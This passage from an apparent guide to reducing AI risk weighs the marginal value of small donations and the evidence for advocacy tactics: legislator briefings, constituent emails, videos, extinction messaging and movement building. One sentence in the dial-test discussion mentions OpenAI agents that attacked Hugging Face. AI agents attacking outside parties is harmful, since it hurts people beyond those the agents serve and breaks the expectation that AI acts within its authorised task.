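Five thousand people who each gave $1,000 a year could fill Toma's gap, but a charity can't safely hire someone for three years with gifts that might stop next month. Toma points out that large commitments over several years let organisations try new approaches in a way that small, restricted grants don't. Small donors can help by promising to give for several years and letting the charity decide how to spend the money.

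### What an extra dollar does

If a large funder would have paid anyway, a small gift to a charity mainly saves the large funder money. The value of each dollar is then:

(1 − f) × a + f × b

Here f is the share of the gift that a large funder would otherwise have provided, a is the good the charity does with an extra dollar, and b is the good the large funder does with a dollar it saves. If f is 70%, a is 1 and b is 0.6, each dollar does 0.72 units of good. Even if f is 100%, each dollar still does 0.6 units, because the large funder can spend the money it saves elsewhere.

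Coefficient says it is limited more by staff time than by money. A dollar it saves might therefore sit unspent for a while, which lowers b. But the shortage of staff time also lowers f for small charities, because nobody at Coefficient has time to look at them. Manifund estimates that 75 people there work on AI safety, so each is responsible for about $13 million a year. Coefficient's smallest AI grants are around $12,000, but a grantmaker with $13 million to give away has little reason to spend a week on a grant that small.

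An extra dollar also does less good as a field's budget grows, since funders usually pay for the best projects first. If every doubling of the budget added the same amount of good, the value of an extra dollar would be inversely proportional to the budget. By that rule, an extra dollar for AI safety in 2026 would do about 31% as much good as in 2025.

Real returns may fall more slowly, because new organisations and researchers create more good uses for money. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project run through Manifund, finished distributing $1 million. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but it could fund only 33, at about $30,000 each. In global health, however, both Coefficient and the charity evaluator GiveWell lowered their standards for funding this year, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. Coefficient now requires half as much good per dollar.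 One would expect this if the best opportunities were running out.

The same rule would make a dollar for nuclear work 68 times as valuable as one for AI safety, if the two problems were equally important and equally easy to influence. Nobody has shown that they are, and the funding totals come from different years. A field can also be short of money because funders tried it and were disappointed, not just because they overlooked it. MacArthur left the nuclear field partly because $100 million hadn't produced the changes it wanted.

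#### A gift of $1,000

Lightcone Infrastructure runs a campus for events in Berkeley and two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. According to Longterm Wiki, it sought about $2 million from individuals to keep operating through 2026. Over a year, that is about $5,500 a day, so $1,000 would pay for a little over four hours of operation.

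The gift doesn't necessarily add those four hours, because Lightcone might have found the money elsewhere. The probabilities and values below are invented, and a value of 1 is the value of a dollar spent on Lightcone's normal work.

| What would have happened without the gift | Probability | Value of each dollar given |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone falls short and has to cut its work | 50% | 1 |
| Other small donors meet the target, so the gift pays for extras | 30% | 0.5 |
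| A large donor fills the gap, so the gift lets that donor fund something else | 20% | 0.6 |

The average is 0.77, so the $1,000 does as much good as $770 of Lightcone's normal work. A donor who thinks another group does 50% more good per dollar should give to it instead, unless that group is much more likely to get the money anyway.

Lightcone's position has also changed since the appeal. In July its head, Oliver Habryka, announced Lightcone Commons, which advises large donors and expects them to grant about $45 million in its first round. A 3% fee on that would bring in up to $1.35 million, though running the service costs money too. Lightcone is probably less likely to fall short now than when it asked for donations. Anyone considering a gift should ask for this year's budget.

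### Where small donors may have an advantage

Lightcone said that institutions had withdrawn for political reasons, not because they doubted its work. A large foundation has a reputation to protect, and one controversial grant can cause trouble for all its other grantees. Very few people notice where a schoolteacher donates $200. When Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, Open Philanthropy said it expected the remaining opportunities to look better for other funders (*An update from Good Ventures*).

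Funders sometimes avoid a project because it is bad. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". The unilateralist's curse applies to donations too, since one optimistic funder can pay for a harmful project that 19 others have refused. A small donor who finds a project that all other funders have turned down should ask them why, and give only if they refused to avoid embarrassment rather than because of the risk of harm.

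Small donors can also offer independence from AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI companies but by default gives the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. A list of a charity's supporters may not show how much it depends on any one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. But a grant record quoted by Longterm Wiki (2026) shows Coefficient alone awarded it $28.7 million over three years. If the announcement counts that whole grant, the other funders supplied very little of the total.

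A few small gifts won't make such an organisation independent. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, and matching it would take nearly 23,000 donors giving $1,000 each. Small gifts make more difference to a watchdog with a budget of $1 million. If the public gives it $300,000, it can publish something that offends its main funder and survive the loss of that funding, though with fewer staff.

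Individual donors' main advantage in funding new projects is time. *Donation guide* suggests that people who study the field can find opportunities that big grantmakers miss, because the grantmakers have less time for each dollar. Someone who knows a talented student may also hear about a project before any institution does. But this advantage is shrinking. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November, averaging about $7,200, and says it decides on its fastest ones in five days on average.

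#### Campaign gifts

American law limits what rich people can give directly to a candidate. In the 2025–2026 cycle, an individual could give a candidate for Congress $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, according to Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). That limit applied until 3 November 2026. The Federal Election Commission adjusts it for inflation every odd-numbered year (Akin Gump, *FEC Issues New Federal Political Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle*, 2025), so the next figure is due in early 2027. Billionaires can still give more through super PACs, but the candidate doesn't control that money.

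*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* made the case for such a gift in unusual detail. It estimated that raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would cost $85,000 to $105,000. At $85,000 per point, a gift of $3,500 would have raised his chance by about 0.04 points, or 1 in 2,400. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* described the race as still close enough for such gifts to matter. Bores lost the primary, but a gift with a 1 in 2,400 chance of changing the result will almost always fail to change it, so his defeat doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

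The estimate's weaker assumption is that Bores's victory would lower existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, which is a lot for one of 435 members of the House. It implies that lowering the risk by 0.01 points would cost $4–5 million, compared with the $100 million that one commenter had seen as the standard for a good bet. The donation would have missed that standard if his effect on the risk were 25 times smaller than assumed. The price of raising his chance of winning by a percentage point also can't have stayed at $85,000 for long, because the $15 million or so that Public First spent on him would then have made victory certain.

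#### Does a donation get you a meeting?

A gift might also help a donor be heard after the election. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its members to discuss a bill banning a chemical. All the members had donated to political campaigns. CREDO told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the members were "local campaign donors" and told the rest that the members were "local constituents".

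| Most senior person the group met | Offices told of donors | Offices told of constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including a deputy chief of staff or legislative director | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 48.4% | 43.3% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and that difference could easily be due to chance, but the people they met were more senior. The percentages in the second row come from just eight of 64 offices and three of 127, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The emails didn't say how much the members had given, or to whom, which suggests that even modest donors might benefit. But staff may have assumed that the members had given much more than they had.

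The experiment provides little evidence on whether meetings change policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to American cities and found no evidence that donors got better access. The two results are compatible, since a city must legally answer such a request whoever sends it, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

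### Do small donors know enough?

Grantmakers read confidential budgets, talk to referees and compare hundreds of applications. Someone choosing where to send $1,000 can't reasonably do the same. Fifty hours of research that improved the result by 20% would add only $200 of value, or $4 an hour. Some of the advice for individuals is also meant for people with much more to give. *My working group on the best donation opportunities* invites enquiries from people whose donation budget is over $30,000 a year.

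A *donor lottery* makes the research worthwhile. A hundred people each put in $1,000, and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all $100,000 goes. Each person has a 1% chance of directing 100 times as much money, so the expected amount they direct is still $1,000. But only the winner has to do the 50 hours of research, and the same 20% improvement is worth $20,000. The winner can also approach funds that are closed to small donors. Lightcone Commons asks that donors see some real chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round, and Longview's private funds require more than $100,000, so a slightly larger lottery could meet both minimums.

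The drawback is that a stranger gives away the other 99 people's money, perhaps to something they dislike. They accepted that risk for an equal chance of choosing, but they may lose interest in the subject if they never get to choose. A lottery also doesn't work for campaign gifts, because American law forbids giving a candidate money in someone else's name.

Pooled funds are simpler because professionals choose the grants, but the donor then depends on the fund's managers. The Long-Term Future Fund used to give $5–6 million a year, but its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts donations but hadn't published any grants by 1 November. The person who runs the new fund also evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons, so giving to several pooled funds may spread the money without adding many independent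 opinions about where it should go. As a compromise, donors can use Manifund to pick an individual who then chooses the projects.

### Will new AI wealth make small gifts irrelevant?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the price on 23 November, its charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth another $112 billion at the initial price.

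Most of this money may go to other causes. If 5% of the $144 billion goes to AI safety, and donors spend a tenth of that each year, AI safety would get an extra $720 million a year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discussed that rate of spending with Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total yearly funding for AI safety, a small gift would then do about 72% as much good as in 2026. If 20% of the money went to AI safety, a small gift would do about 39% as much good.

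The money will also take time to arrive. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Anthropic hasn't said when its fund will start paying out. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Anthropic described the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

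Coefficient argues that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. Small donors who care about AI safety therefore have a reason to give before the new money arrives. Donors who want to fund criticism of Anthropic can wait, since its shareholders are less likely to fund it.

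## Advocacy and public awareness work

Someone with no money to donate and no job at an AI company can still give time to advocacy or public awareness work. Advocacy can reach officials directly, while awareness work influences them only if they respond to what voters care about.

A request to an official has to get through six steps to reduce the danger. The official has to hear it, believe it and act on it in public. Then enough other officials have to agree, the proposal has to become law, and the law has to work. Awareness work adds three steps at the start, because people have to notice the message, keep caring about it, and tell an official or change their vote. If each step succeeded half the time, direct advocacy would succeed about 1.6% of the time and awareness work about 0.2%. But one video can reach millions of people, while a lobbyist can brief only a few legislators a week,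 so awareness work isn't necessarily worse.

### Briefing legislators

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2024 it began contacting British parliamentarians, none of whom it knew. The forum writer lgonza and a co-author compared the results with those of eight other British campaigns. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They acknowledge the conflict of interest.

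| Step | ControlAI's British campaign by 5 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Briefings | More than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on them |
| Support | 125 parliamentarians signed its statement |
| Public statements | 20 on extinction risk from superintelligence |
| Action in Parliament | Two House of Lords debates and one proposed amendment |
| Change in the law | None |

Almost half of the politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. That is impressive for a subject most of them had never discussed. But the statement they signed mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, without calling for the ban ControlAI wants. Only about 46 of the 125 sit in the House of Commons, making up 7% of its members. Another 32 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and can't vote on the amendment.

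The amendment, NC12, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons hadn't considered it by early May. Even if it passed, it wouldn't stop companies from building dangerous systems. MPs who felt they had dealt with superintelligence might then have less interest in stricter rules, just as interest in stricter nuclear rules fell after the 1963 test ban.

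ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, or 31 for each person working on Parliament, which lgonza and the co-author call among the most efficient results they found. Counting all of its 9 to 15 employees, ControlAI gained roughly 6 to 10 supporters a year per employee. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, gained 15 to 22 by the same measure, though it started with well-connected leaders and a popular cause. Neither way of counting is quite fair, because ControlAI's other employees also worked on other countries and on the media.

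A campaign can gain supporters quickly without changing the law. Zero Hour has won the support of 246 parliamentarians since 2020 and is still campaigning for a climate and nature bill. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask did get a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, but that campaign had more than a hundred allied organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs.

ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers, who have little control over what the government proposes. Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can still embarrass a government, especially one of their own party. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* notes that many open letters come from governing-party MPs who want to change their government's position. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) claims that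 the group has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly works. So far, the group has taken the necessary early step of showing that many legislators will listen and sign.

### What a constituent can add

ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers online tools for emailing, writing to or phoning a legislator, and says they take one to three minutes to use. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used them to send over 160,000 messages, according to Andrea.

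PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered" on its *Take action* page. British figures suggest a more modest effect. ControlAI's subscribers in Britain sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza and a co-author credit with gaining five to ten supporters, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

One email therefore has a very small effect, but it takes little time. At two minutes each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 33 to 67 hours. ControlAI's parliamentary staff spent about 55 hours per supporter, assuming they each worked 1,700 hours a year. By this rough measure, volunteers sending emails gained support about as fast as professionals giving briefings. The estimate of five to ten is uncertain, though, and the emails may have worked partly because staff had already spoken to the same politicians.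 One person also couldn't keep up that rate alone, because the tenth email an MP gets from the same person will have less effect than the first.

A meeting takes longer and may achieve more. Michelle, who lives in Oxford, had never written to her MP before PauseAI UK asked its supporters to seek meetings. The group wanted MPs to sign an open letter asking the prime minister for a law making AI companies liable for damage their models cause. PauseAI UK gave her a policy briefing, a draft email and directions to the right entrance. She expected ten minutes, but the MP talked to her and two other constituents for 45. The MP made no promise at the meeting but later signed the letter.

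The meeting went about as well as a first meeting can, but Michelle says she finds it hard to judge how valuable it was. Her MP, Anneliese Dodds, seemed sympathetic but often had different worries about AI. Dodds is on ControlAI's list of supporters, so she may have needed little persuading. A fairer test of whether such meetings help would compare MPs whose constituents asked for one with similar MPs whose constituents didn't.

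One advantage of direct advocacy over a public campaign is that politicians have less reason to take their party's side in a private conversation. Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. In the discussion of *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she says that their personal background, such as technical training or experience of regulation, mattered more than their party. However, she saw only how they behaved in meetings, and they may behave differently when party leaders tell them how to vote.

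### Are there too few advocates?

In 2025 an American advocate counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count used job titles from LinkedIn and organisations' websites. It classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, people in communications or government relations as advocates, and managers and support staff as partly each.

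Advocates argue that policy research reduces risk only when somebody persuades officials to use it. A researcher is well worth hiring when there are many advocates to use the findings, but a field with only a few people should probably have them all do advocacy. On this view, AI governance has several researchers for each advocate, and many of the researchers should move into advocacy.

The count is rough because it depends on quick judgements about who works on what, and the list of names is private. It leaves out ten people at the advocate's own organisation, and counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Many researchers also brief officials. If they spend a tenth of their time doing so and are half as good at it as professionals, the ratio is about 2.8. The advocate also had an interest in the result, because major AI safety funders had refused to support that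 organisation.

A more basic problem is that a ratio doesn't measure how much one more person would add. Every advocate in the country can use the same well-drafted bill, whereas a surveyor's plan is useful on only one building site. Advocates with no good bill to offer may win support for a bad one. Campaign groups also grew quickly in 2026, so the shortage of advocates has probably shrunk. The estimate is a reason for researchers who are good with people to consider advocacy, but it doesn't show that the average researcher should switch.

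### What a video is worth

Most published estimates of the cost-effectiveness of awareness work concern YouTube. Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, calculate a video's "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" as:

views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures how much the audience matters, with 1 for a random person and up to a billion for an audience of only the US president. Qf measures how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. Qm measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message, on a scale from −1 to 1. The total is then divided by the cost of making the video, including the creator's time.

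They estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. By comparison, promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 ordinary minutes per dollar, and paying people the average world income of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10.

Much of the difference can come from how the evaluator weights audiences. Suppose a 12-minute video costs $100,000 and gets a million views, and people watch a third of it on average. That is 40 minutes of viewing per dollar. If the evaluator counts this audience as four times as important as a random one, the figure rises to 160. The video then beats the adverts by a factor of twenty, compared with five without the weight.

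The data were also unreliable. One creator replied that the estimate had got his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and overstated his costs threefold. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389, which would move him from near the bottom to above the range for good channels. He added that viewers of his most popular podcasts watched about 12% on average, while the estimate had assumed 33%.

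A larger problem, which lucia pointed out in a comment, is that the calculation measures how much people watch, not what changes as a result. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* proposes counting what viewers do. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video that did little except urge viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A polished video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations got 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails.

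This suggests a video should ask for one specific thing. At the British rate, however, 2,000 emails would gain only one or two supporters in Parliament. Counting emails also misses slower effects, such as a student changing career three years after watching a video.

A video's popularity is also hard to predict. 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports that the channel's first long video, about a scenario called AI 2027, got 8.9 million views when the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000. Including staff time, it cost 11 cents per hour watched, and the second cost 39 cents. These costs are very low, but most people who start a channel won't match them, and creators whose videos fail rarely publish their figures. A critic in the 80,000 Hours discussion objected that the first video left out important caveats, including how heavily the scenario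 relied on its authors' guesses. Exaggeration may help a video reach more people but leave them less able to judge later claims.

Publicity about a dangerous technology can also attract people to it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned of extinction from AI, but it helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. This is less of a worry for AI now, because every large technology company already knows how valuable it could be, but it is still a worry for engineered pandemics. Someone who wants to warn the public about a new way to make a pathogen should ask why better-informed people have kept quiet, since the unilateralist's curse applies to warnings as well as research.

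### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

People who worry most about extinction disagree over whether to raise it first with the public. Surveys suggest the public has other priorities. The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries in 2025. According to Transformer, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, and women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

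The foundation then helped write *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which gives three reasons why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with their own lives. In a test with 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The paper therefore recommends starting with harms closer to people's everyday lives.

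People won't always act on what they worry about. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed experiments in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to find out which messages would make people act. In its March 2026 trial, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of several harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored lowest at 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some action as well as opinion.

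The two tests gave conflicting results on jobs but consistent results on extinction, which makes the extinction result more convincing. However, signing a petition straight after reading about a harm takes much less commitment than campaigning for years. The average response matters to an organiser who needs thousands of modestly committed people, but one who needs fifty people to run a campaign should focus on the few who respond most strongly, and extinction might motivate those few more than anything else.

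Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, rejects the advice to start with more familiar harms. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that people notice when someone is hiding their real concern and stop trusting them. He also thinks that solving other problems won't prevent extinction. A law against deepfakes, for example, wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence. And he fears there is no time to build up gradually from familiar harms to the risk of extinction.

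He adds that officials respond better to frankness than campaigners expect. At one dinner where people brought up terrorists using AI, an elected official said he was more worried about self-improving AI, which he thought could exist within three years and might lead to a superintelligence that killed everyone. This is only one anecdote, and officials who accept dinner invitations from Soares are probably more interested than most. But about half of the politicians ControlAI briefed signed a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence, which supports his claim.

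Both sides could be right about different audiences. A politician in a private meeting has half an hour to listen, can ask questions, and has a duty to think about national security, none of which is true of a stranger scrolling past a video. The evidence therefore favours mentioning extinction early to officials and starting with something more familiar in public. The honesty objection applies strongly to people who pretend to care about water use because they think it polls well, but much less to someone who worries about both jobs and extinction and mentions jobs first.

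Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests a way to include both. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. The argument for safeguards that worked with all four groups began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes. The argument is a promising draft for a speech, but focus groups are small and turning a dial requires no commitment, so the results don't prove that it would change votes.

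Talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from other harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

### Build a movement or change the politicians?

Protests about superintelligence are still small. PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and one in San Francisco the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Transformer argues that the movement needs people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, data centres and their children's safety. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told the publication that these problems all stem from the unaccountable power of the people who own AI companies.

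Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, objects that a movement with many causes will drop existential risk when it bargains over a law. The midterms give his worry some support, since voters blocked data centres in dozens of places without making any model safer. Transformer replies that a concern at the bottom of the public's list may get no action without allies. They disagree mainly about whether a broad coalition would give up its demands on extinction risk first. The allies could prevent this by agreeing in advance on a short list of demands, including at least one aimed at dangerous models.

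Humans in Control, which the researcher Vael Gates founded in January 2026, is trying to build such a coalition. It talks about jobs, scams and child safety alongside catastrophic risks, and wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Its nearer goal is for whoever wins the 2028 presidential election to act on AI safeguards in early 2029. Volunteers in states with early primaries will go to candidates' events and ask what they would do about AI, before the candidates have settled on their positions. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org, has directed Humans in Control since August.

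Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. If one employee trains ten leaders and each recruits ten people, one salary supports a hundred volunteers, but the group can lose a whole team when a leader loses interest. Humans in Control says it is too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and take on responsibility. Its timetable is also risky, because 2029 may be too late if Soares is right about how little time is left.

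In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, an April post on the forum LessWrong, Kuperman (2026) recommends replacing politicians instead of trying to change their opinions. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and more have opposed the embargo on Cuba than supported it since 1999, but Congress hasn't ended either ban. Kuperman infers that legislators ignore even popular policies when doing so doesn't threaten their re-election. He ends the post by promoting a campaign to get Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, to run for president.

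These examples are good evidence that favourable polls aren't enough. They are weaker evidence for replacing politicians, because a movement that made marijuana or Cuba decide people's votes would also have threatened legislators' jobs. A commenter objected, using invented numbers, that if persuading the likely winner had a 10% chance of success and electing an ideal outsider had a 1% chance, campaigners should choose persuasion. Kuperman replied that they could do both, and that a credible challenger would make other politicians pay attention. That is true of the movement as a whole, but an individual volunteer can spend each evening on only one.

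Both strategies could turn AI safety into one party's cause. lgonza and the co-author note that the Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 British MPs, but only 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. Humans in Control tries to avoid this by questioning candidates of every party. A confrontational style may also put people off. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British trial in which people who read about disruptive climate protests supported climate policies slightly more but were slightly less likely to call themselves environmentalists.

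#### Violence

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written online about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Attacking an executive is wrong, and it is also a poor way to slow a race between companies, because a replacement would face the same rivals. It would also make politicians warier of meeting people like Michelle. Transformer argues that organised politics gives frightened and angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning didn't produce the violence one might have expected. One attack isn't enough evidence to tell whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely, but campaigners can control their language.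 The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

### Two hours a week

Two hours a week is about 100 hours a year. The table ranks the main options by how good the evidence is that they influence decisions, not by how much they might achieve.

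| What to do | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or email your own legislator before a close vote | Randomised experiments on American state legislators | None involved a catastrophic risk, and effects are probably smaller in national legislatures |
| Join a large, peaceful protest | Comparison of Tea Party rallies in wet and dry places | The Tea Party had a major party and television coverage behind it |
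| Meet your legislator with other constituents | Signatures after ControlAI's briefings, and Michelle's account | No comparison with similar legislators whom nobody met |
| Make or share videos | Viewing figures, and one count of emails sent | Nobody has traced a video to a change in policy |
| Lead a local team for a group such as Humans in Control | People are willing to volunteer | The group is too new to have results |

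The option with the best evidence also takes the least time. ControlAI's MicroCommit sends people small tasks that take five minutes a week, or about four hours a year. Someone can contact a legislator about every important vote on AI, laboratory safety or nuclear weapons and still have more than 90 hours left.

Some of that time could go towards persuading other people to make their first call. If someone spends 20 hours persuading 20 neighbours to phone the same state legislator before a close vote, the legislator hears from 21 constituents instead of from one constituent 21 times. The neighbours don't all need to care about extinction, as long as they want the same bill. Asking for a joint meeting is a sensible next step, since three people from Oxford got 45 minutes that way.

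For the remaining hours, a person has to choose work based on weaker evidence and their own skills. A confident speaker might lead a team, and a video editor might make a video that asks viewers to do one thing. Either can test the choice by setting a target for the first three months, such as getting ten people to each contact a legislator, and trying something else if they fall far short.
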